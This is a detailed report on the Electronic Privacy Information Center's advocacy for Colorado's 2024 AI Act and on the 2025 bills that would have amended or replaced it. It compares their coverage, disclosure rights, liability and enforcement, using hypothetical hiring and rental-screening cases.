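# EPIC's advocacy for the Colorado AI Act, 2024–2025

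## What the Colorado AI Act required and how EPIC first judged it

The Colorado AI Act, Senate Bill (SB) 24-205, was a 2024 state law on artificial intelligence systems that help decide who gets a job, a home, a loan or medical care. No US state had previously passed such a broad AI law. It placed duties on the companies that build these systems and the businesses that use them, chiefly to prevent discrimination, and gave people affected by the decisions the right to an explanation and an appeal. The duties were to begin on February 1, 2026. Legislators postponed that date in 2025, and in 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

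The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) is an advocacy group in Washington that works on privacy and open government. EPIC says in a donation appeal that individual supporters fund it, but the appeal doesn't break down its income. Its work on the Colorado law consisted of published comment, a coalition letter in December 2024, and testimony on two competing bills in August 2025. EPIC thought the law was weak in places but worth defending.

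### Which systems the law covered

Almost every duty in the signed act, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), applied to "high-risk" AI systems, which make consequential decisions or are a substantial factor in making them. A decision is consequential if it has a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, employment, lending or other financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. The definition therefore covers offering a loan at a worse rate as well as refusing one.

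The act defined a substantial factor as one that assists in making the decision, could alter the outcome, and comes from an AI system. It also included any AI-generated prediction or recommendation about a person that someone uses as a basis for the decision. This bar was low. For example, if a Denver employer with 200 staff bought software that scores résumés, and a manager read the scores before choosing whom to interview, the software would be high-risk because the scores helped the manager decide and could change the result.

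The act also excluded some technologies from the definition, among them spreadsheets, calculators, spam filters and chatbots that operate under a policy against discriminatory output. These tools lost the exclusion if they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one, so the list reassured vendors more than it narrowed the law. The exclusion for systems that perform "a narrow procedural task" had no such condition. The act treated insurers subject to a separate Colorado insurance statute as compliant, along with banks whose regulators examine them under equivalent AI rules.

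The act addressed algorithmic discrimination, which it defined as unlawful differential treatment or impact, based on a protected trait, that results from using an AI system. The traits included age, race, disability, sex, religion, limited English proficiency and reproductive health. Because the definition covered impact as well as treatment, a tool that screened out older applicants could fall within it even if nobody intended that result. The definition covered only unlawful treatment or impact, so it depended on what other discrimination law already prohibited.

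### What developers and deployers had to do

Under the act, a developer builds or substantially modifies an AI system, and a deployer is a business that uses the system on people. The developer had to tell the deployer what the system was for and which uses were known to be harmful. It also had to supply a high-level summary of the training data, describe the system's limits and discrimination risks, and explain how it had evaluated the system before sale. The deployer would need this material for its own assessment, and the act suggested providing it through model cards and dataset cards (short standard descriptions of a model or its data).

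The developer also had to publish a summary on its website of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. It had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every known deployer if its own testing showed that a system in use had probably caused algorithmic discrimination, or if a deployer credibly reported that it had. The developer could withhold trade secrets from all these disclosures.

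The Denver employer also needed a risk management program, a written policy naming the people and procedures that would find and reduce discrimination risks. The program had to be reasonable given the size of the business, the sensitivity of the data, and a recognized standard such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency.

It also needed an impact assessment, a written review of the system's purpose, data, performance and discrimination risks. The employer had to complete one for each system or group of comparable systems, then repeat it at least annually and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It had to keep the assessments for at least three years after last using the system. Nobody outside would ordinarily see them, though the attorney general could demand a copy, which was exempt from the state's open records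 law.

### What the applicant was owed

Before the decision, the employer had to notify the applicant that it was using a high-risk system, describe the system in plain language, and explain its purpose and the nature of the decision. If existing Colorado law gave the applicant a right to opt out of profiling, the employer had to include that information in the notice.

If the employer rejected an applicant, it also had to state its principal reasons, including how and how much the system contributed to the decision, what type of data the system processed, and where the data came from. The employer had to let the applicant correct wrong personal data and appeal the decision, with human review if technically feasible. It did not have to offer an appeal if doing so would be against the applicant's interests, such as when delay might endanger a life.

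People could appeal an adverse decision without any sign of discrimination. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported when Polis signed the bill that the Colorado Technology Association, which represents more than 300 companies, had complained to him that people could contest a decision "simply because it was adverse". The association read the bill correctly. But it also conceded that applicants would not know whether discrimination had played a part, which is an argument for giving them this right.

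The act also required any business offering an AI system meant to interact with consumers, high-risk or not, to tell them they were dealing with AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonable person.

### Reasonable care, and who could enforce it

Developers and deployers also had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. For developers, this duty of care covered only the uses they intended and had contracted for. A company that took sensible precautions could satisfy the duty even if a biased outcome still occurred.

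The act gave considerable protection to companies that followed the rules, through a rebuttable presumption. If a company had met the act's specific requirements and any rules the attorney general issued, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general showed otherwise.

To use the affirmative defense, a company had to prove that it had discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with a recognized risk framework. Kjersten Forseth, a lobbyist for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a union federation, cited the presumption and the reliance on self-reporting as reasons to oppose the bill. Forseth told senators in April that this amounted to industry self-regulation, according to The Sum & Substance's *Legislators give first nod to precedent-setting artificial intelligence regulation bill*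 (2024). The objection has some force, because much of the evidence would stay in company files until the attorney general asked for it.

Small deployers had lighter duties, but small developers did not. A business with fewer than 50 full-time-equivalent employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessment and the website statement if it did not train the system on its own data, kept to the uses the developer had disclosed, and passed on any suitable impact assessment the developer had supplied. It still had to meet the duty of care and provide the notice, the explanation and the appeal. A rejected applicant at an exempt ten-person firm had the same individual rights as one at the Denver employer, although the smaller firm had to do less internal checking.

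Only the attorney general could enforce the act, by treating a violation as an unfair trade practice under state consumer law. The act expressly ruled out a private right of action, so individuals could not sue over a violation. If the Denver employer never sent the notice, the applicant could only complain to the attorney general's office. The applicant kept any claim under existing discrimination law, and the company could not use the act's presumption or affirmative defense against that claim. The act also did not provide for joint and several liability, which lets an injured person recover the whole loss from either the developer or the deployer.

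### EPIC's verdict in May 2024

The legislature passed the bill on May 8, the last day of its session. EPIC's *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) appeared two days later, while the bill awaited Polis's decision. The post is mostly descriptive. It traced the bill to Connecticut, where Senator James Maroney had worked closely with the Colorado sponsor, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez. The Colorado bill closely mirrored Connecticut's SB 2, which passed the state Senate but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto. The two senators had also led a wider effort that included a bipartisan group of state policymakers. *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, describes the think tank's role in convening that group.

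EPIC evaluated the bill in two sentences. It said the bill had "significant weaknesses" but gave important rights and protections to people subject to high-risk systems, and that without a private right of action, only the attorney general could enforce it. The post identified no other shortcoming. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another Washington advocacy group, gave The Colorado Sun a longer list: very weak enforcement, too broad an exemption for small businesses, and a trade secret exemption that companies could abuse. Scherer still called the bill as good as could be hoped for given its origins. EPIC may have had the same objections, but it did not publish such a list in May.

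EPIC's summary matches the signed act except on two small points. EPIC wrote of "testing requirements", but the act mostly required companies to document the evaluation they had done and set no test for a system to pass. EPIC also understated the law's reach by describing consequential decisions as those affecting "access" to a service, when the act also covered cost and terms.

There is no sign that EPIC took part in the hearings. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) records seventeen witnesses before the House committee on May 4, none of them representing EPIC. Only one supported the bill outright, and eleven wanted amendments. The committee also received written testimony, but the summary does not name who submitted it. Press accounts of the Senate hearing on April 24 mention no EPIC witness either. FastDemocracy's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*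 (2024) reproduces lobbying registrations that list Consumer Reports in support but do not include EPIC among the clients. EPIC's documented part in 2024 therefore consists of commentary and the December letter.

### A law open to revision from the start

EPIC also said that the law could change before it took effect. It pointed to the attorney general's power to make rules, which the Connecticut bill lacked, and to a workgroup that would study the law before February 2026. The act did not delay its start date until the study was done, but nearly everyone involved expected changes. The Colorado Sun (2024) reported that Rodriguez told senators at a hearing in April that there would be another year "to come back and do tweaks".

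Business groups wanted the study to come before the law. The Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce, which represents over 1,000 businesses, sent Drea Modugno to the Senate hearing to ask for a no vote. Modugno (2024), in *SB24-205 Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence*, supported the bill's intent but objected to its haste and cost. The chamber argued that Connecticut had consulted widely, but that the same rules would affect Colorado more because technology is a major industry there. It warned that broad definitions, long disclosures and possibly uneven enforcement would discourage local companies from innovating, and that startups unable to afford compliance would stay out of the market. It also warned that Colorado would become an outlier and lose ground to competitors.

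In its notes for the hearing, the chamber made a sharper objection to the draft, which defined algorithmic discrimination as a condition that "materially increases the risk" of unlawful treatment. It argued that this wording could put a company at fault even if no discrimination occurred. The signed act instead covers use that "results in" unlawful treatment or impact. This change addressed the complaint about the definition, although the duty of care still required companies to guard against foreseeable risks. The exemption for small deployers partly addressed the complaint about cost, but startups that built high-risk systems had no equivalent exemption.

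The House passed the bill 41–22, with about half a dozen Democrats opposed, and the Senate passed it 28–7, according to The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*. Governor Polis, a former technology entrepreneur, signed it on May 17 and attached a letter explaining his misgivings. He objected to "a complex compliance regime" for everyone developing or deploying AI in the state and urged legislators to "significantly improve" the law before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. He also worried that a patchwork of state rules would dampen innovation. In the letter, he advised industry leaders and others to use the time before the start date to "fine tune the provisions", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

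That delay, more than 20 months from signature, seems to have made the signature possible. Amid talk of a veto, Polis had told reporters earlier in May that the delay left ample room for improvements. The signing statement tied the delay to the work of a legislative task force, according to the law firm Manatt's summary, *Colorado Enacts Law Regulating High Risk AI Here*.

The task force came from a separate bill, HB 24-1468, which had passed its first House committee 6–5 on May 1, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For HB24-1468* (2024). The bill enlarged an existing legislative panel from 15 members to 17 and extended its work to bias in AI, The Colorado Sun reported. The bill also required the panel to include an expert in generative AI and an advocate for people who have suffered discrimination by AI or facial recognition. Representative Brianna Titone, one of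 the bill's two sponsors, also sponsored SB 24-205 in the House.

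## What EPIC and its allies asked for, and the 2025 regular session

In December 2024, EPIC and 12 other groups wrote to Colorado legislators, who were expected to amend the law before it took effect. Six of the signatories were Colorado groups, including the state's ACLU and AFL-CIO, and the other seven were national. One of the national groups, the Consumer Federation of America, announced the letter on December 10 in *CFA Joins Coalition of Advocates Calling for Pro-Consumer Updates* (2024).

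EPIC's post in May had named only one weakness, the lack of a private right of action. The letter, which the Consumer Federation of America also published, gave a much fuller list. The groups asked legislators to keep five provisions:

- the broad definition of covered systems
- notice to people when a company uses AI to help decide about them
- impact assessments that test for discrimination
- the right to an explanation and to an appeal before a human
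- the attorney general's power to make rules

They also asked for five changes:

- a ban on selling or using discriminatory AI decision systems
- fuller notices, and explanations that people can act on
- impact assessments that also test whether a system is valid and whether it risks breaking consumer, labor or other laws
- removal of loopholes, along with "unnecessary and overbroad" presumptions and defenses
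- a right for consumers and local district attorneys to go to court

The coalition gave its reasoning and much of its proposed wording in *Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) Coalition Letter*, a set of slides for the legislative task force. The slides list EPIC as a signatory but do not show who drafted each proposed change to the act, so the detailed proposals can be attributed only to the coalition as a whole. One proposal drew on Minnesota's privacy law, which lets people find out what they could have done to get a different decision. The coalition wanted Colorado to bar companies from using any system whose decisions they could not explain in this way.

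The coalition also warned businesses that it would push to delete the Act's trade-secret exemption if anyone tried to renegotiate it. An early version of the 2024 bill had let companies withhold anything they considered "confidential or proprietary", and the groups had accepted the narrower exemption as a compromise.

### The "controlling factor" test

The act covered systems whose output assisted in a decision and could change it. The coalition opposed replacing this test with a "controlling factor" test, a phrase that suggests the AI must dominate the decision. It objected that the company itself would judge whether the AI did so.

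At the Denver employer, managers read résumé scores before choosing whom to interview. The employer could say that the score is one factor among many and that a manager makes the final decision, even if the manager nearly always follows the score. It would then conclude that the law did not apply and send no notice. Applicants would not learn that software had scored them, so nobody outside the company could challenge its conclusion.

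The coalition's evidence came from New York City. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires employers to commission annual bias audits of automated hiring tools, post the results and notify candidates. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.

*Null Compliance* (2024) tested what employers did in practice. The researchers came from Cornell University, the Data & Society Research Institute and Consumer Reports, according to Consumer Reports' *New Research*. Consumer Reports also signed the coalition letter. In late 2023, 155 students posed as job seekers and searched for disclosures from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, including 14 reports and 12 notices from the 267 employers then advertising jobs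 in the city.

The coalition told the task force that companies had "almost totally ignored" the law, which is more than the study established. An employer with no posted audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that the rules did not cover its tool, or might have broken the law. The researchers could not tell which, and called this uncertainty "null compliance". They also drew most of their sample from employers that hire Cornell graduates.

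But the uncertainty itself supports the coalition's argument about self-exemption. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a disclaimer saying the law did not cover its tool. The definition may not be the only cause, since the city relied on complaints and could not investigate on its own initiative. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) warned employers of increased risk, so they may face closer scrutiny now.

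Businesses also objected to the existing test, saying they could not tell whether the law covered them. Ruthie Barko of TechNet, an industry group, wanted the law to apply only where no human reviews the decision, according to TSS Colorado's *In a surprise move, legislators kill bill to loosen AI regulations*.

BSA, a trade association for software companies, proposed different wording in a marked-up copy of the act on the Colorado General Assembly's website. An AI output would be a substantial factor only if it altered the outcome, whereas the act required only that it could. A system would be high-risk only if someone had designed or modified it to make consequential decisions. This second change has some logic, because a vendor knows what it built a product to do but can't foresee every use. A business that turned a general-purpose tool into a decision-making one would also have counted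 as modifying it and taken on a developer's duties. But to show that a score altered an outcome, an applicant would need to know what the manager would have done without it. The company would hold the key evidence, much as it would under a "controlling factor" test, though BSA did not use that phrase.

The Chamber of Progress, a tech industry association, told the task force in *Implementation and potential modification of SB 24-205* (2025) that legislators could hardly define AI without regulating all consumer software, and that they had conceded this by giving the act a long list of exceptions. (The letter is dated December 17, 2025, apparently a mistake for 2024, since it asks for a delay that legislators had already granted by the later date.) The letter also cited news of the coalition's demands and warned that covering more companies, with less time to prepare, would be "a recipe for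 chaos". The coalition had broader definitions from California and Texas ready to propose if legislators reconsidered the act's definition.

### A ban on discrimination or a duty of care

The act's duty of care required only reasonable precautions against discrimination. The coalition argued that American law generally prohibits discrimination whether or not anyone took care to prevent it, and that the Supreme Court had held 50 years earlier that a violation does not require intent. This argument is too broad, since some discrimination claims do require proof of intent. But it is right about laws that prohibit unjustified disparate impact, under which an employer's careful preparation is not in itself a defense.

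The coalition also worried about the signal that a softer standard for AI would send. It said such a standard would be perverse when one biased system could violate the rights of thousands or millions of people.

A ban would have changed less for the Denver employer than the slides imply. Older applicants whom its software unlawfully screened out could already sue under discrimination law. The ban would have changed more for developers, because the coalition wanted to prohibit selling discriminatory systems as well as using them.

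BSA's redline kept the duty of care and the presumption. The Chamber of Progress argued that Colorado didn't need a general AI law because its civil rights laws already applied to algorithms, and that legislators should close any gaps sector by sector. It also said that extra rules for online conduct could give companies a reason to discriminate offline instead. The coalition also appealed to existing civil rights law, but as the model for a stronger AI law.

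### Who may sue

The act did not allow the private lawsuits that Colorado consumer law normally allows over unfair trade practices. The coalition proposed deleting both the attorney general's "exclusive" authority and the sentence ruling out a private right of action, so that consumers and district attorneys could also enforce the law. It argued that states across the country were already failing to enforce their privacy laws.

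It also wanted to narrow the defense for companies that find and fix their own violations. A company would have to show that the violation was accidental, that it affected fewer than 100 people, and that reasonable checks would not have revealed it.

BSA's redline left enforcement to the attorney general alone and kept the bar on private suits. The Chamber of Progress did not address lawsuits directly but stressed that startups already faced significant obligations even where their products' effect on civil rights was unclear.

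### What SB 25-318 would have changed

On April 28, 2025, nine days before the session ended, Senator Rodriguez and Representative Titone introduced *Senate Bill 25-318* to amend the law. The bill gave the coalition much of what it wanted on disclosure while sharply reducing the number of businesses and decisions covered.

The bill's new list of risks for impact assessments nearly copied the coalition's redline, including accessibility for people who are "pregnant, breastfeeding, or disabled". Notices would have had to explain which personal traits a system evaluated, how it evaluated them, and why they mattered to the decision. A deployer that could not provide accurate disclosures could not have used the system. The bill also would have narrowed the defense for companies that fix their own violations. It set a limit of 1,000 affected consumers, compared with the coalition's proposed 100,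 and gave companies seven days to fix the violation.

The bill was a setback for the coalition on discrimination itself. It repealed the duty of care and the accompanying presumption without replacing them with a ban. It also repealed the duties to report discrimination to the attorney general, which BSA's redline had also removed. Private individuals still could not sue.

The bill redefined algorithmic discrimination as the use of an AI system that results in a violation of an existing anti-discrimination law. Byte Back (2025), a legal blog, called this narrower than the act's definition. The practical difference is hard to judge, because the act already covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. Under the new wording, at least, no one could have argued that the act's list of traits, such as limited English proficiency, added protections that other laws lacked.

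The bill also revived a version of the dispute over controlling factors. The risk program, the impact assessment, and the rights to correct data and appeal would apply only if AI was the "principal basis" for a decision, meaning that no human was meaningfully involved. A company could avoid these duties if a manager seriously considered the available data and had authority to change the outcome, and the company would still decide for itself whether its process met that standard. But notices and explanations remained tied to the broader "substantial factor" test, so people covered by the law would at least know that a system existed.

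The right to appeal narrowed in other ways. A person could appeal only if the decision rested on incorrect personal data or on unlawful information or inferences. They could not appeal if the decision was time-limited or if someone else had already taken the only opening. TSS Colorado reported that business leaders had called the act's appeals process untenable.

The exemptions for smaller businesses were large at first and then shrank:

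| Dates | General exemption for deployers | Exemption for hiring from outside the company |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2027 | None before January 2027, then under 500 employees | Any size |
| April 2027 to March 2028 | Under 500 | Under 500 |
| April 2028 to March 2029 | Under 250 | Under 500 |
| April 2029 to March 2030 | Under 100 | Under 250 |
| From April 2030 | Under 100 | Under 15 |

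The general exemption removed the impact assessment, the risk program and the rights to correct data and to appeal, but not the notice or explanation. The hiring exemption removed all of a deployer's duties under the main section. If the 200-person Denver employer met conditions on how it used the software and shared any suitable assessment from the developer, it would have owed applicants no notice or explanation until spring 2030.

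According to Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25-318* (2025), the bill would also have clarified that the state probation service's computer systems were not high-risk.

Most of the remaining duties moved to January 1, 2027. Notices and explanations were due on May 1, 2026, but the attorney general could not enforce them until 2027.

### The May 5 hearing

None of the nine witnesses at the Senate committee hearing supported the bill. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25-318* (2025) records that five opposed it, four from the Colorado Technology Association and one from the Denver Metro Chamber of Commerce. Three more, from TechNet, the Information Technology Industry Council and the Colorado Bankers Association, wanted amendments. The ninth, Kjersten Forseth of the Colorado AFL-CIO, was neutral.

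The bankers' president, Jenifer Waller, objected that banks would have to notify customers whenever they declined a transaction for suspected fraud, The Colorado Sun reported. The text gave some grounds for this concern, since it listed banking transactions as a covered service and excluded anti-fraud tools only if they were not a substantial factor in a consequential decision. Forseth said that labor and consumer groups had given the industry "90% of what they wanted" and that tech companies could not agree among themselves.

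The hearing record lists no EPIC witness, and no EPIC statement on the Colorado law is known from January to May 2025. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) mentions the failed 2025 attempts to amend the law but does not mention any EPIC role in them. EPIC's only documented opposition to weakening the law in this session is therefore the December letter. Five of the letter's other signatories wrote a two-page explainer for legislators, described in Consumer Reports' *CR joins allies in explaining what to know about Colorado’s AI law*.

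Attorney General Phil Weiser, who would have to enforce the law, called the bill "inadequate" in written testimony and recommended a one-year delay unless legislators could fix it before the session ended (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*). He wanted developers to carry out impact assessments, with startups exempt, and deployers perhaps only to disclose their use of AI. He warned that the duties on deployers would create "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department. This supports the coalition's fear of weak enforcement, although Weiser wanted to reduce the duties and the coalition wanted to let more people enforce them.

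Rodriguez had come prepared to drop most of the bill and only move the law's start from February 1 to April 14, 2026. After the technology association continued its opposition, he decided not to offer that change. Senator Mark Baisley, a Republican, then proposed amendment L.014, which would have delayed the law to January 1, 2027. It failed 3–4 on party lines. On Rodriguez's motion, the committee voted 5–2 to postpone the bill indefinitely, which killed it. One Republican, Senator Liston, joined the four Democrats.

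### The last attempts at a delay

The defeat seems to have surprised Governor Polis, who had pledged with Weiser and Rodriguez in 2024 to revise the law. Later that day Polis sent legislators a letter asking them to delay the law until January 2027. Weiser also signed the letter, as did Denver Mayor Mike Johnston, US Senator Michael Bennet, and US Representatives Joe Neguse and Brittany Pettersen, all Democrats. By then it was too late to pass a new bill before the session ended on May 7.

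Supporters of a delay therefore turned to SB 25-322, an unrelated bill about the attorney general's office that the House could still amend. On the night of May 6, Representative William Lindstedt proposed an amendment delaying the AI Act until January 2027, according to Government Technology's *Colorado House Fails in Late-Night Move to Slow AI Rules* (2025) and TSS Colorado's *Late-night legislative drama attempts to extend deadline for implementation of artificial-intelligence regulations* (2025). Colorado Politics' *Fix to 2024 AI bill causes tension, Democrat legislator sinks efforts* (2025) instead attributes the amendment to Representative Shannon Bird, the bill's House sponsor.

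SB 25-322 needed preliminary approval by midnight. House leaders limited debate to an hour, and members approved the amended bill on a voice vote, but one procedural step remained. A motion to cut off further amendments failed 30–34. Titone, who had failed to substitute a delay to April 14, 2026, then kept talking about new amendments until the deadline passed, and the bill died.

Titone argued that companies had had plenty of time to prepare and would use any extra time to seek repeal. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Historic AI Law Survives Without Delay (So Far)* (2025) reported that the law kept its February 2026 start date, but that technology groups were soon urging Polis to call a special session.

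## The two August 2025 bills on which EPIC testified

Governor Polis called legislators back to Denver on August 21, 2025, mainly to close a $1.2 billion revenue shortfall that followed changes in federal tax law, according to Colorado Newsline's *At least 4 bills to reform sweeping AI law expected* (2025). In his order, printed in the Colorado Senate's *2025B Senate Cumulative Journal* (2025), he also told them to address the "impending and costly implementation" of AI legislation. He wanted simpler requirements that would cost less to meet and suggested giving companies more time, Andrews (2025) reported in *Colorado AI Act faces potential changes in special legislative session*. Senator Rodriguez did not want to debate AI in a special session, according to Axios' *Colorado debates AI law ahead of special session* (2025), but he introduced a bill.

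Legislators proposed four bills on the Colorado AI Act. Two came from Republicans and had little chance in the Democratic-controlled legislature, according to MultiState's *Lawmakers to Decide the Future of Colorado’s AI Law* (2025). EPIC testified on the other two, both of which would have repealed the 2024 act. Rodriguez's AI Sunshine Act (SB 25B-004) would have replaced it with rights to disclosure and data correction. HB 25B-1008, from Democratic Representatives William Lindstedt and Michael Carter, would have relied mainly on existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law.

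### Which systems each bill covered

A Colorado Senate committee amended the Sunshine Act, *Senate Bill 25B-004*, on August 21. The amended bill covered any technology that processed personal characteristics and produced an output that was "a contributing factor" in a decision. It applied to decisions in the same eight areas as the 2024 act, including jobs, housing and health care. A score counted as a contributing factor if a human reviewer considered it.

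The 2024 act already covered most such scores. The bigger change was that the Sunshine Act also covered software few people would call AI. Its definition included statistics and "other data-processing techniques", which could include a program that follows fixed rules written by people. Legislative Council Staff's *SB 25B-004 Fiscal Note* (2025) described the definition in the introduced bill as broader than the 2024 act's. The state's technology office estimated that the bill would affect at least 19 state computer systems, such as those that determine eligibility for benefits.

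The amended bill excluded individual bank transactions and banks' anti-fraud tools, which had worried the bankers in May. It also exempted developers who released every component of their system for anyone to use, modify and share.

The main notice duty in *House Bill 25B-1008*, as introduced, was much narrower. It applied only if an AI system communicated with the consumer, in words, sound or images, while granting or refusing a service in one of the eight areas. It did not clearly cover systems that evaluated people without communicating with them.

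### What people would have learned

Under the Sunshine Act, a deployer had to notify people before using a system to help make a decision about them. The notice had to include the developer's name, the product's name and version, a description of the decision, and the stage at which the system would be used.

Within 30 days of using the system, the deployer would also have had to list the types and sources of personal characteristics involved and identify the 20 that most influenced the output, or all of them if there were fewer. Successful applicants would have received this list too, whereas the 2024 act required an explanation only after an adverse decision. People could then have seen the data and inferences the system had used about them and corrected any errors.

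The House bill required a business to tell consumers before an interaction that they would be dealing with AI, and to name the developer and the product. If people could mistake another chatbot for a human, its developer had to disclose that it was AI only if the consumer asked. The 2024 act was stricter because it required a general chatbot notice whether or not the consumer asked. The House bill gave people no explanation after a decision and no right to see or correct their data.

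Both bills dropped the 2024 act's impact assessments, risk management programs, duty of care and right to appeal. But the Sunshine Act still required developers to analyze whether foreseeable uses or misuses of a system might violate consumer-protection or civil rights law, give deployers that analysis, and describe what they had done to reduce the risks. Bloomberg Law's *Businesses Face Softer AI Rules in Potential Colorado Compromise* (2025) reported two days before the session that developers would no longer have to assess their systems proactively for discrimination, which is too strong a description of the amended bill.

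### Liability, enforcement and dates

The Sunshine Act made developers and deployers jointly and severally liable when a deployer's use of a system facilitated a violation of law. A developer could escape this liability by showing that the deployer had misused the system, that the developer had taken all reasonable steps to prevent the misuse, and that it either could not have foreseen the misuse or had specifically prohibited it.

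The House bill stated that designing, developing or using AI could be grounds for liability under existing consumer-protection and anti-discrimination law. According to its official summary, individuals could file a discrimination complaint against a developer with the Colorado Civil Rights Division. Contractors selling AI products to public bodies had to certify that they complied with the bill and cover the public body's costs if they did not.

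Neither bill created a private right of action. The House bill gave the attorney general exclusive authority to enforce its AI provisions. The Sunshine Act had no such clause, so district attorneys could probably have enforced it too, as EPIC's coalition had wanted.

Critics feared that the House bill would also block lawsuits that existing law allowed. Lindstedt amended it in committee to make clear that people could still sue under the consumer-protection and anti-discrimination acts, according to TSS Colorado's *Special session opens with legislators advancing competing AI bills* (2025). The original text already said it did not alter existing rights, so the amendment may have mainly clarified the bill.

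The Sunshine Act kept the 2024 act's start date of February 1, 2026, while the House bill's duties would have begun on January 1, 2027. Colorado Politics' *New AI bill in Colorado would mandate disclosure of ‘non-human’ nature* (2025) reported that the House bill would postpone the 2024 act until then, but the bill's text would have repealed the act about 90 days after the session, so neither the old duties nor the new ones would have applied during 2026.

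### A renter refused after a screening score

Suppose a landlord in Aurora with 60 employees buys software that scores applicants using court, credit and rental records. The software gives a renter a low score because it wrongly matched the renter to another person's eviction record. A manager reads the score and refuses the application.

| | SB 24-205 | AI Sunshine Act, as amended in committee | HB 25B-1008, as introduced |
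|---|---|---|---|
| Before the decision | Notice that the landlord uses a high-risk system, and its purpose | Notice naming the developer, product and version, and the stage of use | Probably no notice |
| After the refusal | Main reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of data | Types and sources of data, and up to 20 characteristics that most influenced the score | No explanation |
| The false eviction record | Right to correct it | Right to see and correct it | No new right to correct it |
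| Contesting the refusal | Appeal, with human review if feasible | No appeal | No appeal |
| If the refusal was also discriminatory | Existing discrimination claims | Existing claims, with joint and several liability for the developer | Existing claims, with express provision for developer liability |

The renter would probably have received no notice under the House bill because the software only gave the manager a score and never communicated with the renter. If the landlord had instead used a chatbot to take the application and refuse it, the bill would have required a notice before the conversation.

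The attorney general might have argued that software interacts with a renter if it sends the rejection email itself. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* proposed covering only systems "designed to interact" with consumers, which would have made it harder to include a scoring tool. The House bill's developer liability provision would also have done little for a renter who never learned that a developer's software had produced a score.

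The Sunshine Act would have given the renter the best chance of finding the mistake, since the false eviction record would probably appear on the list. But the bill did not require the landlord to reconsider the application after correcting the record. The 2024 act did give the renter an appeal, though the apartment might have gone to someone else by then.

### EPIC's testimony and its case for the Sunshine Act

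Committees in both chambers heard the bills on August 21. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary for SB25B-004* (2025) lists 45 witnesses at the Senate hearing. Of these, 26 supported the Sunshine Act, 14 wanted amendments, three opposed it and two were neutral. None of the nine witnesses in May had supported Rodriguez's earlier bill.

Kara Williams testified in support. The Senate record lists Williams as "representing themself", but in an August 25 post, EPIC (2025) identified Williams as its law fellow and presented the testimony as part of its own advocacy. The difference may only reflect how Williams registered to speak. EPIC also said its senior counsel, Calli Schroeder, had testified against HB 25B-1008 in the House. The post gives both witnesses' positions and EPIC's reasons but does not quote their testimony.

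EPIC argued that the Sunshine Act kept the most important individual rights: to know about a system, to receive an explanation of how and why a decision was made, and to see and correct personal data. The bill did include the first and last of these. The explanation was weaker than EPIC suggested, because a list of characteristics that influenced a score does not show why a manager refused an application. The 2024 act had required reasons for the decision itself.

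EPIC said the bill would "pare" the act down but did not list in its post what the bill removed. In December, EPIC's coalition had asked legislators to keep impact assessments and human appeals and to replace the duty of care with a ban on discriminatory systems. The Sunshine Act contained none of these, but it covered more systems and made developers share liability for violations. This was a reasonable compromise if the alternative was the House bill.

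Other supporters presented the bill as a compromise. The ACLU of Colorado said it contained "bare minimum protections". David Stauss, a privacy lawyer, had told Andrews before the session that advocacy groups would probably give up the right to appeal and accept a weaker duty of care.

EPIC described the Sunshine Act as the product of negotiations between public interest and labor groups and Colorado's schools, hospitals, banks and small businesses. The amended text does contain concessions to banks and public bodies, and the Colorado Bankers Association, which had wanted changes to the May bill, was now neutral. Even if these groups negotiated over the text, not all of them endorsed it. Two witnesses for CASE, an association of school executives, still wanted amendments, and a coalition of small AI companies opposed the bill.

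### Whether the House bill only repeated existing law

EPIC said HB 25B-1008 offered no real protections because it "merely reiterates existing law". In EPIC's view, the bill only prohibited businesses from using AI to discriminate and from lying to customers about whether they used it.

This was largely true of discrimination by businesses using AI. Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25B-1008 Fiscal Note* (2025) observed that Colorado law already prohibited discrimination. But the note also said the bill might produce complaints the state would not otherwise receive, which suggests that its provision on developers could have had some effect. The requirement for contractors to cover public bodies' costs also did more than restate discrimination law.

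EPIC also understated the chatbot provision. A business that must announce its use of AI before an interaction has a greater duty than one that must not lie about it. But the 2024 act already required a similar announcement, so much of this protection was new only compared with having no AI law.

EPIC's claims about what the bill took away were better supported. People affected by a decision would have lost their rights to an explanation, a correction and an appeal, and companies would no longer have had to assess their systems for discrimination. The House bill replaced none of these protections.

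### The objections to the Sunshine Act

Technology companies objected most strongly to the list of 20 characteristics. The Consumer Technology Association (2025), a national trade group with more than 1,200 member companies, wrote to Rodriguez the day before the hearings. It welcomed the end of impact assessments and the absence of a new private right of action. But it said the list was probably not technologically feasible, and that companies would very likely be unable to meet many of the access and correction requirements. It asked for a delay until at least 2027.

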